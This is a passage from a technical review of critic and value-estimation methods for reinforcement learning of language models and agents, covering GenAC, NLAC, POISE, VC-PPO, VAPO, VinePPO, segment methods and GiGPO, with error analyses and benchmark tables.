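The critic trains in three stages. It first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. It then trains by reinforcement learning on outcomes while the policy stays frozen, with a reward of

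$$1-(R-\hat v)^2$$

for a prediction $\hat v$ and outcome $R$, or zero if the code can't find a score. As with an ordinary critic's squared-error loss, the best prediction is the true chance of success. In the last stage, critic and policy train together.

The next table gives mean squared errors against Monte Carlo values, with and without the description of the policy and the instruction to infer its abilities.

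| Reasoning critic | With policy details | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

An ordinary critic of the same size had an error of about 0.067. GPT-5 had a larger error despite its reasoning, because it lacked information on how often this policy succeeds or recovers from mistakes. Details about the policy also account for almost half of GenAC's advantage over the ordinary critic.

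The reasoning critic was also better at comparing possible next segments. It picked the better of two 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary critic, and the best of eight 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent. Its advantage in squared error was larger on unfamiliar problems. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition, its error was 0.025, about half the ordinary critic's 0.052.

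The critics in these comparisons differ in more than the amount of computation. The reasoning critic keeps the language model's original output layer and learns from GPT-5's examples, while the ordinary critic starts with a new output layer. GPT-5's examples matter little, since skipping them gave an error of 0.056. Testing a critic that outputs its integer score immediately would show how much of the difference comes from the reasoning.

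The policy improved only slightly. GenAC averaged 51.9 per cent on six maths benchmarks in a single run. VC-PPO, a version of PPO that trains its critic before the policy, averaged 50.9 over three runs, and its best run reached 51.2. Almost all of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks.

Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. They calculate that scoring ten segments per response instead of about 33 would reduce this to about 1.3 times PPO's computation, but they did not test how scoring fewer segments affects the policy.

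### Critics that return text

A critic's written analysis can also serve as advice. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced text values, which a language model writes by summarising several attempts or by combining one observed step with its evaluation of the next state. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method, NLAC, that trains the critic to predict the future from single steps.

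After an action, the model writes a short prediction of what will happen and whether the task will succeed. NLAC trains this prediction by bootstrapping in text. It takes the state that actually followed the action, has the model predict what will happen from there, and merges that state and the new prediction into a target description. The model then turns its predictions into a critique, rewrites the action in response, and learns to produce the rewritten action directly. In the invoice task, the model might note in its critique that the account has no invoices and suggest logging in to the other one.

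Hong and colleagues tested NLAC on the guessing game 20 Questions and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools and a database. The scores are success rates in per cent. The method in the middle row uses the same kind of critic to choose among sampled actions instead of rewriting them.

| Method | 20 Questions, 7B | 20 Questions, 32B | τ-bench retail, 7B | τ-bench retail, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
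| PPO | 17.2 | 24.0 | 31 | 52 |
| Text critic, choosing among actions | 24.2 | 31.4 | 29 | 51 |
| NLAC | 26.0 | 32.1 | 42 | 56 |

On the retail tasks, the text critic helped only when the model used its critiques to rewrite actions. The critiques seem to help mainly by describing what the policy should do differently, rather than by providing better value estimates. When a separate language model converted them into probabilities, they explained 33 per cent of the variance in retail outcomes, while a numerical critic trained on the same attempts explained 41 per cent, though the conversion may lose some information.

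The policy copies the rewritten action, so a wrong critique can teach it a wrong action directly. The guarantee for baselines doesn't apply here.

### Reading value from the policy's internal states

POISE, the method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), uses information that takes much less compute to obtain. It fits a linear regression, called a probe, to numbers that the policy already computes. The inputs are activations from one of the network's middle layers, taken near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the policy was about each token.

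The probe predicts one number per problem, the policy's chance of solving it. Because it reads the end of a response, using its prediction as a baseline for that response would bias the update. POISE therefore makes two attempts at each problem and uses the internal states from each to predict the baseline for the other. On seven maths benchmarks, POISE scored 50.1 per cent, while PPO with a full token-level critic scored 49.3. When Choi and colleagues used each response's own internal states for its baseline, the score fell to 40.7.

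So a simple probe can extract useful information about difficulty from the policy's internal states. The policy had already written its full reasoning by the time the probe read the final states, so that information may have taken a lot of computation to produce. POISE also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so these results don't show whether a probe could detect which step changed the chance of success.

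### More information or more computation?

The results suggest that missing information is a more immediate problem for critics than a lack of reasoning. Single-pass critics improved greatly when they could read other attempts, even when the critics were a fraction of the usual size, while GPT-5's reasoning could not make up for its lack of knowledge about the policy. Earlier results with Hista, which estimates value from similar points in other attempts, also support this conclusion.

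But the two explanations overlap, because a reference attempt contains the result of hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning that the critic then doesn't have to do itself. The success of πPPO therefore doesn't refute the claim that one pass is too limited to judge a solution unaided. A critic that sees only the problem and the partial solution cannot work out how the current policy behaves, however long it reasons.

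πPPO beat PPO by 6.8 and 3.7 points and GenAC beat VC-PPO by about one, but these gains don't show whether references or reasoning help more, because the experiments used different starting models, training problems and benchmarks. A fair test would train four critics on the same policy: one with references, one with reasoning, one with both and one with neither. It should also measure how well each critic tracks local changes, because πPPO's correlation of 0.2 leaves plenty of room for reasoning to help.

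### Evidence on multi-turn tasks

Of these methods, only NLAC was tested on tasks with many turns, and its critic evaluates single actions, not whole subtasks. Liang and colleagues and Shan and colleagues trained only on mathematics. Choi and colleagues also covered code, science, logic, simulation and tables, but always with one response per problem. For future work, they suggest tracking how a probe's prediction changes from turn to turn.

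References could be especially useful to a critic for agents. In the invoice task, a failed attempt that logged in to the old account would show the critic why the page it reached has a value near zero, even though it looks like any other logged-in page. Tasks that the agent never completes are more difficult. In mathematics, πPPO can give the critic the true answer to such a task, but a web task may have no short answer that shows whether the agent is on the right path.

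## Why do value errors grow with the length of the task?

A critic's errors tend to grow with task length for four reasons. First, a critic trained on its own predictions passes errors back from one step to the next. Second, the signal from the final reward weakens before it reaches the early steps. Third, successes become rarer. Fourth, the critic has to estimate values for more varied states while the policy keeps changing. Training on full outcomes removes the first two problems but brings back the noise of the whole trajectory. Dividing a task into subtasks leaves fewer points where errors can accumulate, but each remaining error affects a whole subtask.

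*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence from language agents. The study tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld and WebShop by sampling several possible actions from the same point in an attempt and running fresh continuations of each. It sorted these points into three groups by the number of steps left. On both benchmarks, the critic explained less of the variation in value when more steps were left, and its accuracy at picking the better of two actions fell almost to chance. The test itself may account for part of that fall. Early actions often differ less in true value, so noise in the continuations hides more of the difference. The group furthest from the end may also contain more attempts that ran to the turn limit and failed.

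### Small errors add up

Suppose the critic trains on one-step targets, so its target at each step is the reward plus its own prediction for the next state. Take a task in which every state leads to exactly one next state, with γ = 1. The true values satisfy $V(s_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})$, but the critic's predictions $V_\phi$ satisfy this only approximately. Write the mismatch and the critic's error as

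$$e_t=V_\phi(s_t)-r_t-V_\phi(s_{t+1}),\qquad \varepsilon_t=V_\phi(s_t)-V(s_t)$$

The mismatch is the one-step residual from GAE with its sign reversed. Substituting $r_t=V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$ gives $e_t=\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t+1}$. There is no error at the end of the task, where the value is known, so adding up the mismatches leaves

$$\varepsilon_0=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}e_t$$

The error at the start is the sum of all the later mismatches. If a task has 100 steps and each mismatch has size 0.01, the error at the start is 1.0 when they all have the same sign, which is as large as the whole reward. If their signs are independent, the typical error is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The average squared mismatch is 0.0001 in both cases, so the training loss is the same. When the environment's replies are partly random, the error at the start is the average of this sum over the possible continuations.

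*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives this result and lists when errors grow more slowly. A fully converged table of values has no mismatches to add up. Discounting also limits the growth, to about 100 steps at γ = 0.995, but language-model training usually sets γ to 1.

A large error at the start distorts credit only if it differs between actions, because an error that is the same after every possible action cancels. If two actions lead to separate 100-step paths, each with an independent error of about 0.1, the comparison between them has an error of about 0.14. In the invoice task, an error of that size would hide the 0.1 advantage of logging in.

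### Tests in games and robotics

Two studies tested this argument on simple games and simulated robots. Neither used a language model.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared a learner that bootstrapped after every step with one that bootstrapped after 64 steps, using a game called the combination lock. The agent moves along a line of states and has to learn which of two actions in each state moves it forward, because the other sends it back to the start. It receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. On lines of 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell sooner as the line grew. Both learners had similar training errors, but the one-step learner had much larger value errors, and these increased with distance from the goal. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little.

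They then trained four standard methods on four difficult robotics tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. None solved all four. With more data, the methods generally got better at arranging two cubes, but all of them failed completely with eight. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters didn't fix this. Bootstrapping over several steps improved the results on many of the tasks. Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with values, because on the eight-cube task a method that copied recorded behaviour and had no critic did better when it chose intermediate goals first.

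Xu and colleagues measured the one-step learner's error on a similar combination lock and found that it grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. Accumulation alone can't explain this, because eight times as many steps should multiply the error by about three if the mismatches are independent and by eight if they share a sign. The individual mismatches must have grown too, perhaps because training stopped before accurate values had spread back to the start.

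Longer targets computed from old data, such as 64-step targets, include the recorded agent's mistakes, so they underestimate what a better policy would achieve. Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, extends a target past a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. HQL succeeded 74 per cent of the time on six sets of robotics tasks, compared with 49 per cent for the best fixed target length, eight steps. On a second benchmark with episodes of up to 5,000 steps, a version of HQL that groups actions scored 82 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the best alternative, in one run each.

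However, 77 per cent of HQL's targets still covered only one step, and the average target covered about 1.3 steps. Under the paper's formula, that would reduce the accumulated error by only about an eighth if the mismatches stayed the same size. HQL's gains therefore seem to come mostly from choosing which targets to extend, as Xu and colleagues also conclude.

The mismatches add up to the error at the start for any critic, including a language model's, because this is an algebraic identity. Whether errors build up this way during training depends on how the critic is trained. ArCHer trains its turn-level critic on bootstrapped targets, so the warning applies to it directly. Many recent versions of PPO instead train the critic on the final outcome, so the mismatches don't cause the error at the start, even though they still add up to it. Old data is also mostly not a problem for PPO, because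 its attempts come from the current policy or a very recent one.

### The final reward fades

With GAE at λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier.

The same formula can supply the critic's targets, each of which is the current prediction plus the estimated advantage. If the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and the attempt succeeds, the target for a token 100 steps from the end is only 0.503, so the critic learns almost nothing there from the success. Information about the outcome moves back roughly 1/(1 − λ) = 20 tokens in each round of training, so it would take about 400 rounds to reach the start of an 8,000-token response. Until then, the targets at early tokens come almost entirely from the critic's own predictions.

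### How a bad start shortened responses

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that a poor initial critic can make value errors on long tasks much worse. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO on competition maths that requires long reasoning, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, as is common. That reward model had been trained to score only complete responses, and it gave lower scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's predictions rose during a response even when the reasoning wasn't improving. At λ = 0.95, a steady rise of 0.001 per token adds about 0.02 to the advantage of every token except those near the end. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this bias toward earlier tokens.

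Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- **Value pretraining:** the critic first trains on the outcomes of responses from a frozen policy.
- **Separate λ values:** the critic trains with λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ.

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9 per cent on AIME, the US mathematics competition, compared with 5.6 for ordinary PPO and 35.8 for GRPO. Pretraining the critic for longer did not always help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic had begun to overfit.

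How the critic is initialised matters for agents too. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a multi-turn policy collapsed immediately when its critic started with random weights and had no warm-up. A critic that initially predicted 0.1 for every state prevented the collapse about as well as a warm-up did. This fits the explanation from VC-PPO, because a constant prediction doesn't favour some steps over others, even though it contains no information about progress.

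### Adapting λ to the length of the response

Several of the same researchers extended VC-PPO in Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *VAPO*. For a response of length $l$, VAPO sets the policy's λ to

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

with α = 0.05. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. VAPO scored 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME questions, ten points more than DAPO. The table gives the scores with each change to value estimation removed.

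| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without length-adapted λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The losses from removing VAPO's seven changes to PPO one at a time add up to 123 points, but the total gain over PPO is only 55, so the losses don't measure independent contributions. Several changes evidently depend on one another. Without value pretraining, for example, the response length collapses again and the other changes can't help much.

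Nor does the length-adapted λ bring the final reward back to the start of the response. For long responses, the weight of the final reward at the first token is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\Big)^{l}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

With α = 0.05, this is about two billionths. At a fixed λ of 0.95, the reward reaches back about 20 tokens at any length, whereas in VAPO it reaches back about 5 per cent of the response, or 400 tokens out of 8,000. The critic's predictions still determine nearly all the credit for the first part of a response. VAPO's success suggests that a critic trained on full outcomes can be accurate enough for this.

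### Rare successes

If a policy completes each of 20 subtasks with probability 0.95, it completes all of them 36 per cent of the time. At 0.8 per subtask, that falls to 1.2 per cent, and a batch of 128 attempts contains one or two successes. The critic then has few positive examples from which to learn which early states are promising.

The differences in value the critic has to detect also shrink as tasks get longer. The next table assumes a success rate of 0.8 for each subtask. Its last column gives the number of fresh continuations, started after the first subtask is done, needed for the standard error to equal the gain in value from completing that subtask.

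| Subtasks in the task | Value at the start | Gain from completing the first subtask | Continuations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.082 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.027 | 161 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,710 |

On the longest task, a critic with an error of 0.01 could easily miss the gain. Its average error might still be very low, because predicting 0 at the start of every attempt would be almost right. When successes are rare, the error grows relative to the differences in value between states, even if it doesn't grow in absolute terms.

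*The Variance of Thought* (2026) proves that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining horizon in tasks of this kind. It recommends a critic that predicts the logarithm of the value. In the example above, each completed subtask multiplies the chance of success by 1.25, which raises the logarithm by 0.22 however far away the end is. The paper predicts that such critics will do best at long horizons, but they still need some successes to learn from. TPPO's critic similarly predicts log-odds, which nearly equal the logarithm of the value when success is rare.

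VAPO addresses the shortage more directly by also training the policy to imitate its own correct responses. Without this training, its AIME score fell from 60 to 54 per cent.

### More varied states and a changing policy

All attempts at a task start from the same prompt, but they soon diverge. With three plausible replies at each turn, ten turns can produce 59,049 different histories, so the critic rarely trains on the same late state twice. The flatter predictions that Li and colleagues found on larger FrozenLake grids may have a similar cause.

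This mechanism mainly affects late states, while the others mainly affect early ones, which may help explain why studies disagree about where critics are worst. Liang and colleagues found that the squared error of PPO's critic generally grew towards the end of a maths response, whereas Liu and colleagues found the weakest predictions far from the end. The results also depend on the measure used. True values spread out towards 0 and 1 as the outcome becomes settled, so a critic with flat predictions has a larger squared error late in a response even if it was no better earlier on.

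Changes in the policy have the largest effect on the value of early states. Suppose training raises the success rate of each subtask from 0.95 to 0.97. With one subtask left, the true value rises by 0.02. With 20 left, it rises from 0.36 to 0.54, so a critic that was correct before the update is now too low by 0.18. Yue and colleagues set the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's to help the critic adjust to these changes.

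A critic's squared-error loss can rise even when it predicts the policy's success rate exactly. If that rate improves from 10 to 50 per cent, the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because the outcomes become harder to predict. Liu and colleagues saw the critic's loss fall early in training and later rise again, which they took as a sign of instability, but the rise alone doesn't show that the critic was unstable.

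A method called SCALE adds a separate prediction of success and gives it less weight in the policy update when it is unreliable. The weight is the product of two scores that measure how much better the critic predicts than a constant would, so two scores of 0.3 give a weight of 0.09. SCALE improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods compared. However, it computes a single weight for each training update, so early steps get the same weight as late ones even though the critic was less accurate on the early ones.

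### What λ = 1 costs

Setting λ to 1 keeps errors in the critic's later predictions from biasing the policy's update, but the credit for each action then includes the noise from every later step. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance from this noise can grow exponentially with the horizon. With a reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the return cannot exceed 0.25, but the gain that training has to detect can shrink exponentially, as in the table above.

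Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the noise in the policy gradient is at most $CH$ when λ = 1, there is no baseline and rewards are between 0 and 1. Here $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ limits the average squared size of each step's gradient. The number of attempts needed per update may therefore grow in proportion to $H$. This is only an upper bound, and Zhang cautions that the actual variance also depends on the baseline, the kinds of trajectory and how the gradients of different actions are related.

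Wei and colleagues also tested the trade-off in Pendulum, a simple control task, with a reward only at the end. They compared GRPO, which never bootstraps, with a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake PPO when attempts lasted 5 steps, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. As the task got longer, noise became a bigger problem than the critic's bias. But PPO's critic trained on full outcomes and had access to information hidden from the policy, so these runs largely avoided the accumulation of value errors described earlier.

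Yuan and colleagues also found that some bootstrapping helped the policy. With a pretrained critic that kept λ = 1 for its own targets, AIME scores varied with the policy's λ:

| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

Another table in the paper lists the same 29.4 as the score without separate λ values. The two entries have identical AIME and science scores and differ only in their coding scores, so they may come from the same run with λ = 1 throughout. If so, VC-PPO's results don't show what happens when a pretrained critic trains with λ below 1.

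Later work uses values of λ closer to 1 for the policy. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but validation performance then declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning, and the best compromise was VAPO's formula with α = 0.4. *Le Critique* (2026) tested λ = 0.999888, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.4 at the first of 8,192 tokens. It concludes that a coarse search over λ can easily miss an important range just below 1.

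| Setting for the policy | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.000000002 |
| Wei and colleagues' PPO with the most bootstrapping, α = 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, α = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| *Le Critique*, λ = 0.999888 at 8,192 tokens | 0.40 |
| Wei and colleagues' PPO with the least bootstrapping, α = 1.5 | 0.51 |

### Do subtasks shorten the horizon or move the error?

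Dividing a task into subtasks can reduce the accumulated error, because the critic can bootstrap less often. Suppose a 100-step task consists of five subtasks of 20 steps, and the critic bootstraps only at the end of each. Five mismatches then add up, instead of the 100 from bootstrapping at every step. If each mismatch is still 0.01, the error at the start of the task falls from 1.0 to 0.05 when they share a sign, and from 0.1 to about 0.02 when they are independent.

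The mismatches may be larger than that, because the critic now has to predict across 20 steps at a time. The advantage disappears if mismatches with the same sign reach 0.2, or if independent ones reach about 0.045. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for groups of $h$ actions. Grouping reduces the factor by which errors accumulate from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma^h)$. With γ = 0.99 and groups of ten, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5, but each target still depends on the critic's prediction at the end of the group.

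An error at that point also affects more of the policy's decisions, because local credit spreads it to every step in the subtask. Errors can still accumulate across subtasks, and longer tasks usually have more subtasks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a two-level hierarchy only reduces the problem.

Checkable sub-goals can help when successes are rare, whereas bootstrapping at subtask boundaries doesn't make successes more common. If a program can tell whether each subtask succeeded, a critic can learn each subtask's success rate from plentiful examples and multiply the rates to estimate the value of the whole task. Errors in the rates then compound. If the true rate is 0.95 for each of 20 subtasks and the critic estimates 0.96, it values the whole task at 0.44 instead of 0.36.

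CARL did best with λ at or near 0 between tool events, which suggests that accepting more bias from the critic in return for less variance can be worthwhile for language models if the critic is well prepared.

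## When are extra rollouts or group comparisons better than a learned critic?

Extra rollouts, which are fresh continuations from the middle of an attempt, tend to beat a learned critic when restarting and finishing an attempt take little time and compute, as with short maths solutions. Group comparisons add almost no computation of their own, but they require several attempts at the same task, and they can judge single steps only where those attempts pass through the same state. A critic is most useful when attempts are slow, expensive or impossible to repeat.

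### Restarting from the middle of a solution

Kazemnejad and colleagues started this line of work for language models in 2024 with VinePPO. It replaces PPO's critic with Monte Carlo value estimates. VinePPO splits a solution into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and samples nine continuations from the start of each step to estimate the value there. Each step's credit is the change in estimated value across it. The continuations are used only for these estimates, and VinePPO trains on the original solutions.

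In one problem, the model had to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It set x to 4 instead of setting f(x) to 4, and that step received a credit of −0.6.

VinePPO scored higher than PPO and GRPO with both models tested, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each training step took longer than with PPO, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy. The table gives the figures for VinePPO and PPO on MATH, using the same hardware.

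| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time, as reported | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Reduction in time, from the average step times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |

The last two rows are inconsistent for the smaller model, perhaps because step times changed during training, but both show VinePPO was faster. VinePPO used settings tuned for PPO, so the comparison is unlikely to favour it.

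### What PPO's critic got wrong

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the larger model's critic on MATH against reference values computed from 256 fresh continuations. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference value. PPO's critic started low and rose to about 65 per cent correct during training, while VinePPO's estimates stayed between 70 and 90 per cent.

The critic did worse at comparing steps, performing near chance (20 per cent) for most of training when it had to pick the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew as the solution progressed, whereas VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later steps are more varied.

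Yet the critic explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in the reference values, which usually counts as good. As in the newer accuracy tests described earlier, a critic can capture large differences in value but still be unable to rank similar steps.

The 0.05 threshold is also a poor measure of accuracy at uncertain states. With nine continuations, every VinePPO estimate is a multiple of 1/9. Neither 4/9 nor 5/9 is within 0.05 of 0.5, so an estimate can never count as correct at a state with a reference value of 0.5. VinePPO's high score must come mostly from states where success or failure was nearly certain.

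The critic's errors may not fully explain PPO's lower scores. The PPO runs used λ = 1, the best setting the team found, so the critic's errors could not bias the average update. VinePPO both replaced the critic's values and switched to local credit, which is less noisy. Running PPO at λ = 1 with Monte Carlo values as the baseline would separate the effects of these two changes.

### The price of a Monte Carlo value

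Suppose we sample eight continuations from each of nine evenly spaced interior points in an attempt. The first point has 90 per cent of the attempt left, the second 80 per cent, and so on down to 10 per cent. These fractions add up to 4.5, so the continuations require as much generation as 8 × 4.5 = 36 full attempts. In general, $K$ continuations from each of $m$ such points require as much generation as $Km/2$ full attempts.

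The standard error of one value estimate is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, and a step's credit includes the errors of two estimates. The next table gives the compute needed for nine points and the errors when both values are near 0.5.

| Continuations per point | Error of one value | Error of a step's credit | Cost in full attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 36 |
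| 32 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 144 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 900 |

Eight continuations therefore often miss small changes. If a step raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, its estimated credit is negative about a quarter of the time and zero almost a fifth of the time.

Large changes in value are much easier to detect, and estimates at a dead end have no noise. In the invoice task, every continuation from the old account's page fails, so the estimate is exactly 0, whereas the critic in the earlier example predicted 0.6. From a page with a value of 0.5, all eight continuations would fail only 0.4 per cent of the time. This may be why VinePPO works with few continuations, since most steps in its maths solutions barely change the value and a few change it a lot.

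Training averages over many attempts, so no single credit has to be accurate. Continuations are worthwhile if they reduce noise with less compute than extra full attempts would. Suppose an attempt has a starting value of 0.5 and ten segments that contribute equally to the variance of the outcome. Whole-attempt credit has a variance of 0.25. Local credit with exact values would have an average variance of 0.025, and eight continuations per boundary add about 0.031, for a total of 0.056. Averaging about 4.4 times as many full attempts would reduce the noise by the same amount, so on this estimate, the continuations are worthwhile if a training step with them takes less than about 4.4 times as much compute.

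VinePPO's larger model met that condition easily. Solutions to MATH problems have about eight steps, so nine continuations per step amount to roughly 40 extra solutions for each one in the batch. Yet a training step took only 1.9 times as long, because short solutions are quick to generate and the continuations need no training pass. For the smaller model, a step took 4.8 times as long, slightly above the estimated limit, but VinePPO still did better.

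In the runs by Wei and colleagues with an agent that works in a computer terminal, however, generating attempts took about 80 per cent of GRPO's estimated GPU time. Adding the equivalent of 36 attempts for each training attempt would multiply a step's GPU time by about 0.2 + 0.8 × 37 ≈ 30, before counting sandboxes and calls to outside tools.

### Fewer restarts and shared attempts

Restarting from fewer points reduces the compute needed for extra rollouts, and training on the continuations instead of discarding them wastes less of it. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Segment Policy Optimization*.

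The chain version restarts from segment boundaries, like VinePPO, but chooses them differently. The idea is that value rarely changes while the model is writing text it was almost certain to write, so the method places a boundary after every fifth token that the policy gave a probability below 0.9. A boundary after every second such token did slightly better, and one after every hundredth did much worse.

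The method also updates only the uncertain tokens in each segment. Guo and colleagues tested this token mask separately on GSM8K, with the same 1.1-billion-parameter model that VinePPO used. The scores are percentages.

| Credit | Update all tokens | Update only uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one credit per solution | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Chain version, one credit per segment | 55.0 | 56.7 |

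Segment credit adds 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it, so the mask alone provides most of the gain over ordinary GRPO and needs no extra continuations. Their effects may partly overlap, since both reduce updates to text that had little effect on the result.

The tree version is for longer solutions. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and then finishes each continuation in six ways, which gives 216 solutions. A branch's value is the average result of the solutions that grow from it, and its credit is its value minus the average value of its siblings. All branches with non-zero credit can train the policy. If every solution ran to 2,048 tokens, the tree would generate about 208,000 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate solutions.

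However, the credit is fairly coarse. Everything after the first 1,200 tokens is one segment, and its value is a single outcome. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, that segment can cover most of the solution.

On 500 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the tree scored 73.6 per cent when limited to 2,000 tokens, against 62.0 for GRPO. At 4,000 tokens the scores were 82.8 and 75.2, and at 32,000 they were 84.8 and 84.0. The model seems mainly to have learned to reach answers in fewer tokens. With the 2,000-token limit, the tree was also ahead throughout training when the two methods were compared at equal running time. But the GRPO runs did not use the mask, which had added almost eight points on GSM8K, so these results don't isolate the effect of the tree. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of the long-solution tests because they considered it too slow.

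### Attempts that reach the same state

GRPO already makes several attempts at each task. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use those attempts to judge single actions. Their method, GiGPO, groups all the actions the agent took from the same environment state, such as the same page of an online shop. Each action's step credit is the discounted return that followed it minus the average for that state. GiGPO adds this to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

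Suppose five of eight attempts at the invoice task reach the logged-in page. Four of the five find the list of invoices, and three of those four open the right one. With γ = 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the average return is 0.75 on the list page, so opening the right invoice gets +0.25 and opening the wrong one gets −0.75. The average return on the logged-in page is 0.6, so the correct click that led to the list gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 in the attempt that later opened the wrong invoice.

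GiGPO therefore uses the state average as a baseline, and its credit still includes all the luck that follows an action. VinePPO also estimates the value after the action, so a later mistake wouldn't affect the credit for finding the list. In return, GiGPO needs no extra attempts. Its additional calculations took 0.54 seconds in a training step of about 363 seconds, or 0.15 per cent. (The paper's figure of less than 0.002 per cent appears to be a slip.)

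The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, divided by the standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, not divided | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat PPO's critic in every column, but the size of the gap is uncertain. All the methods used the same settings, which may not have suited PPO. In Peng and colleagues' later runs, PPO did better with the smaller model on ALFWorld, though still much worse than GiGPO. HiPER, which has a critic designed for subtasks, later scored higher than GiGPO on both benchmarks, so the results don't show that grouping by state beats every critic.

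GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65 per cent of the states in a set of attempts appeared at least twice, partly because a poorly trained agent keeps returning to the same states. The largest groups of matching states shrank as the agent improved, and late in training most groups had six to eight members, about one for each of the eight attempts. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attempts had become consistent. But if all the attempts take the same action in a state, the comparison there reflects only chance differences in what happens later.

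Real websites make matching harder. As *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, GiGPO needs a rule for when two states count as the same. A rule that requires identical text might never match pages that display the time. If nothing matches, the step credits are zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. A loose rule might treat the right account and the old one as the same page, although their values are 0.5 and 0. That would mostly add noise, because the shared average still acts as a baseline. Feng and colleagues suggest approximate matching, and Hista, described earlier, does something similar with hidden states.

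### Continuations from a random player

*ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a much faster player for the continuations. The 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds per move, so 36 extra attempts of 50 moves each would take 1.5 to 3 hours if run one after another. A player that moves at random can finish more than 1,000 games of 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, in under three seconds.

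The value of a position is the average return of these random games. In the PPO version of the method, training uses a weighted average of this value and a learned critic's prediction. Yu and colleagues tested it on variants of 2048 and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, that the model had not trained on. They started training from either the base model or a version fine-tuned on examples of looking ahead. Higher scores are better.

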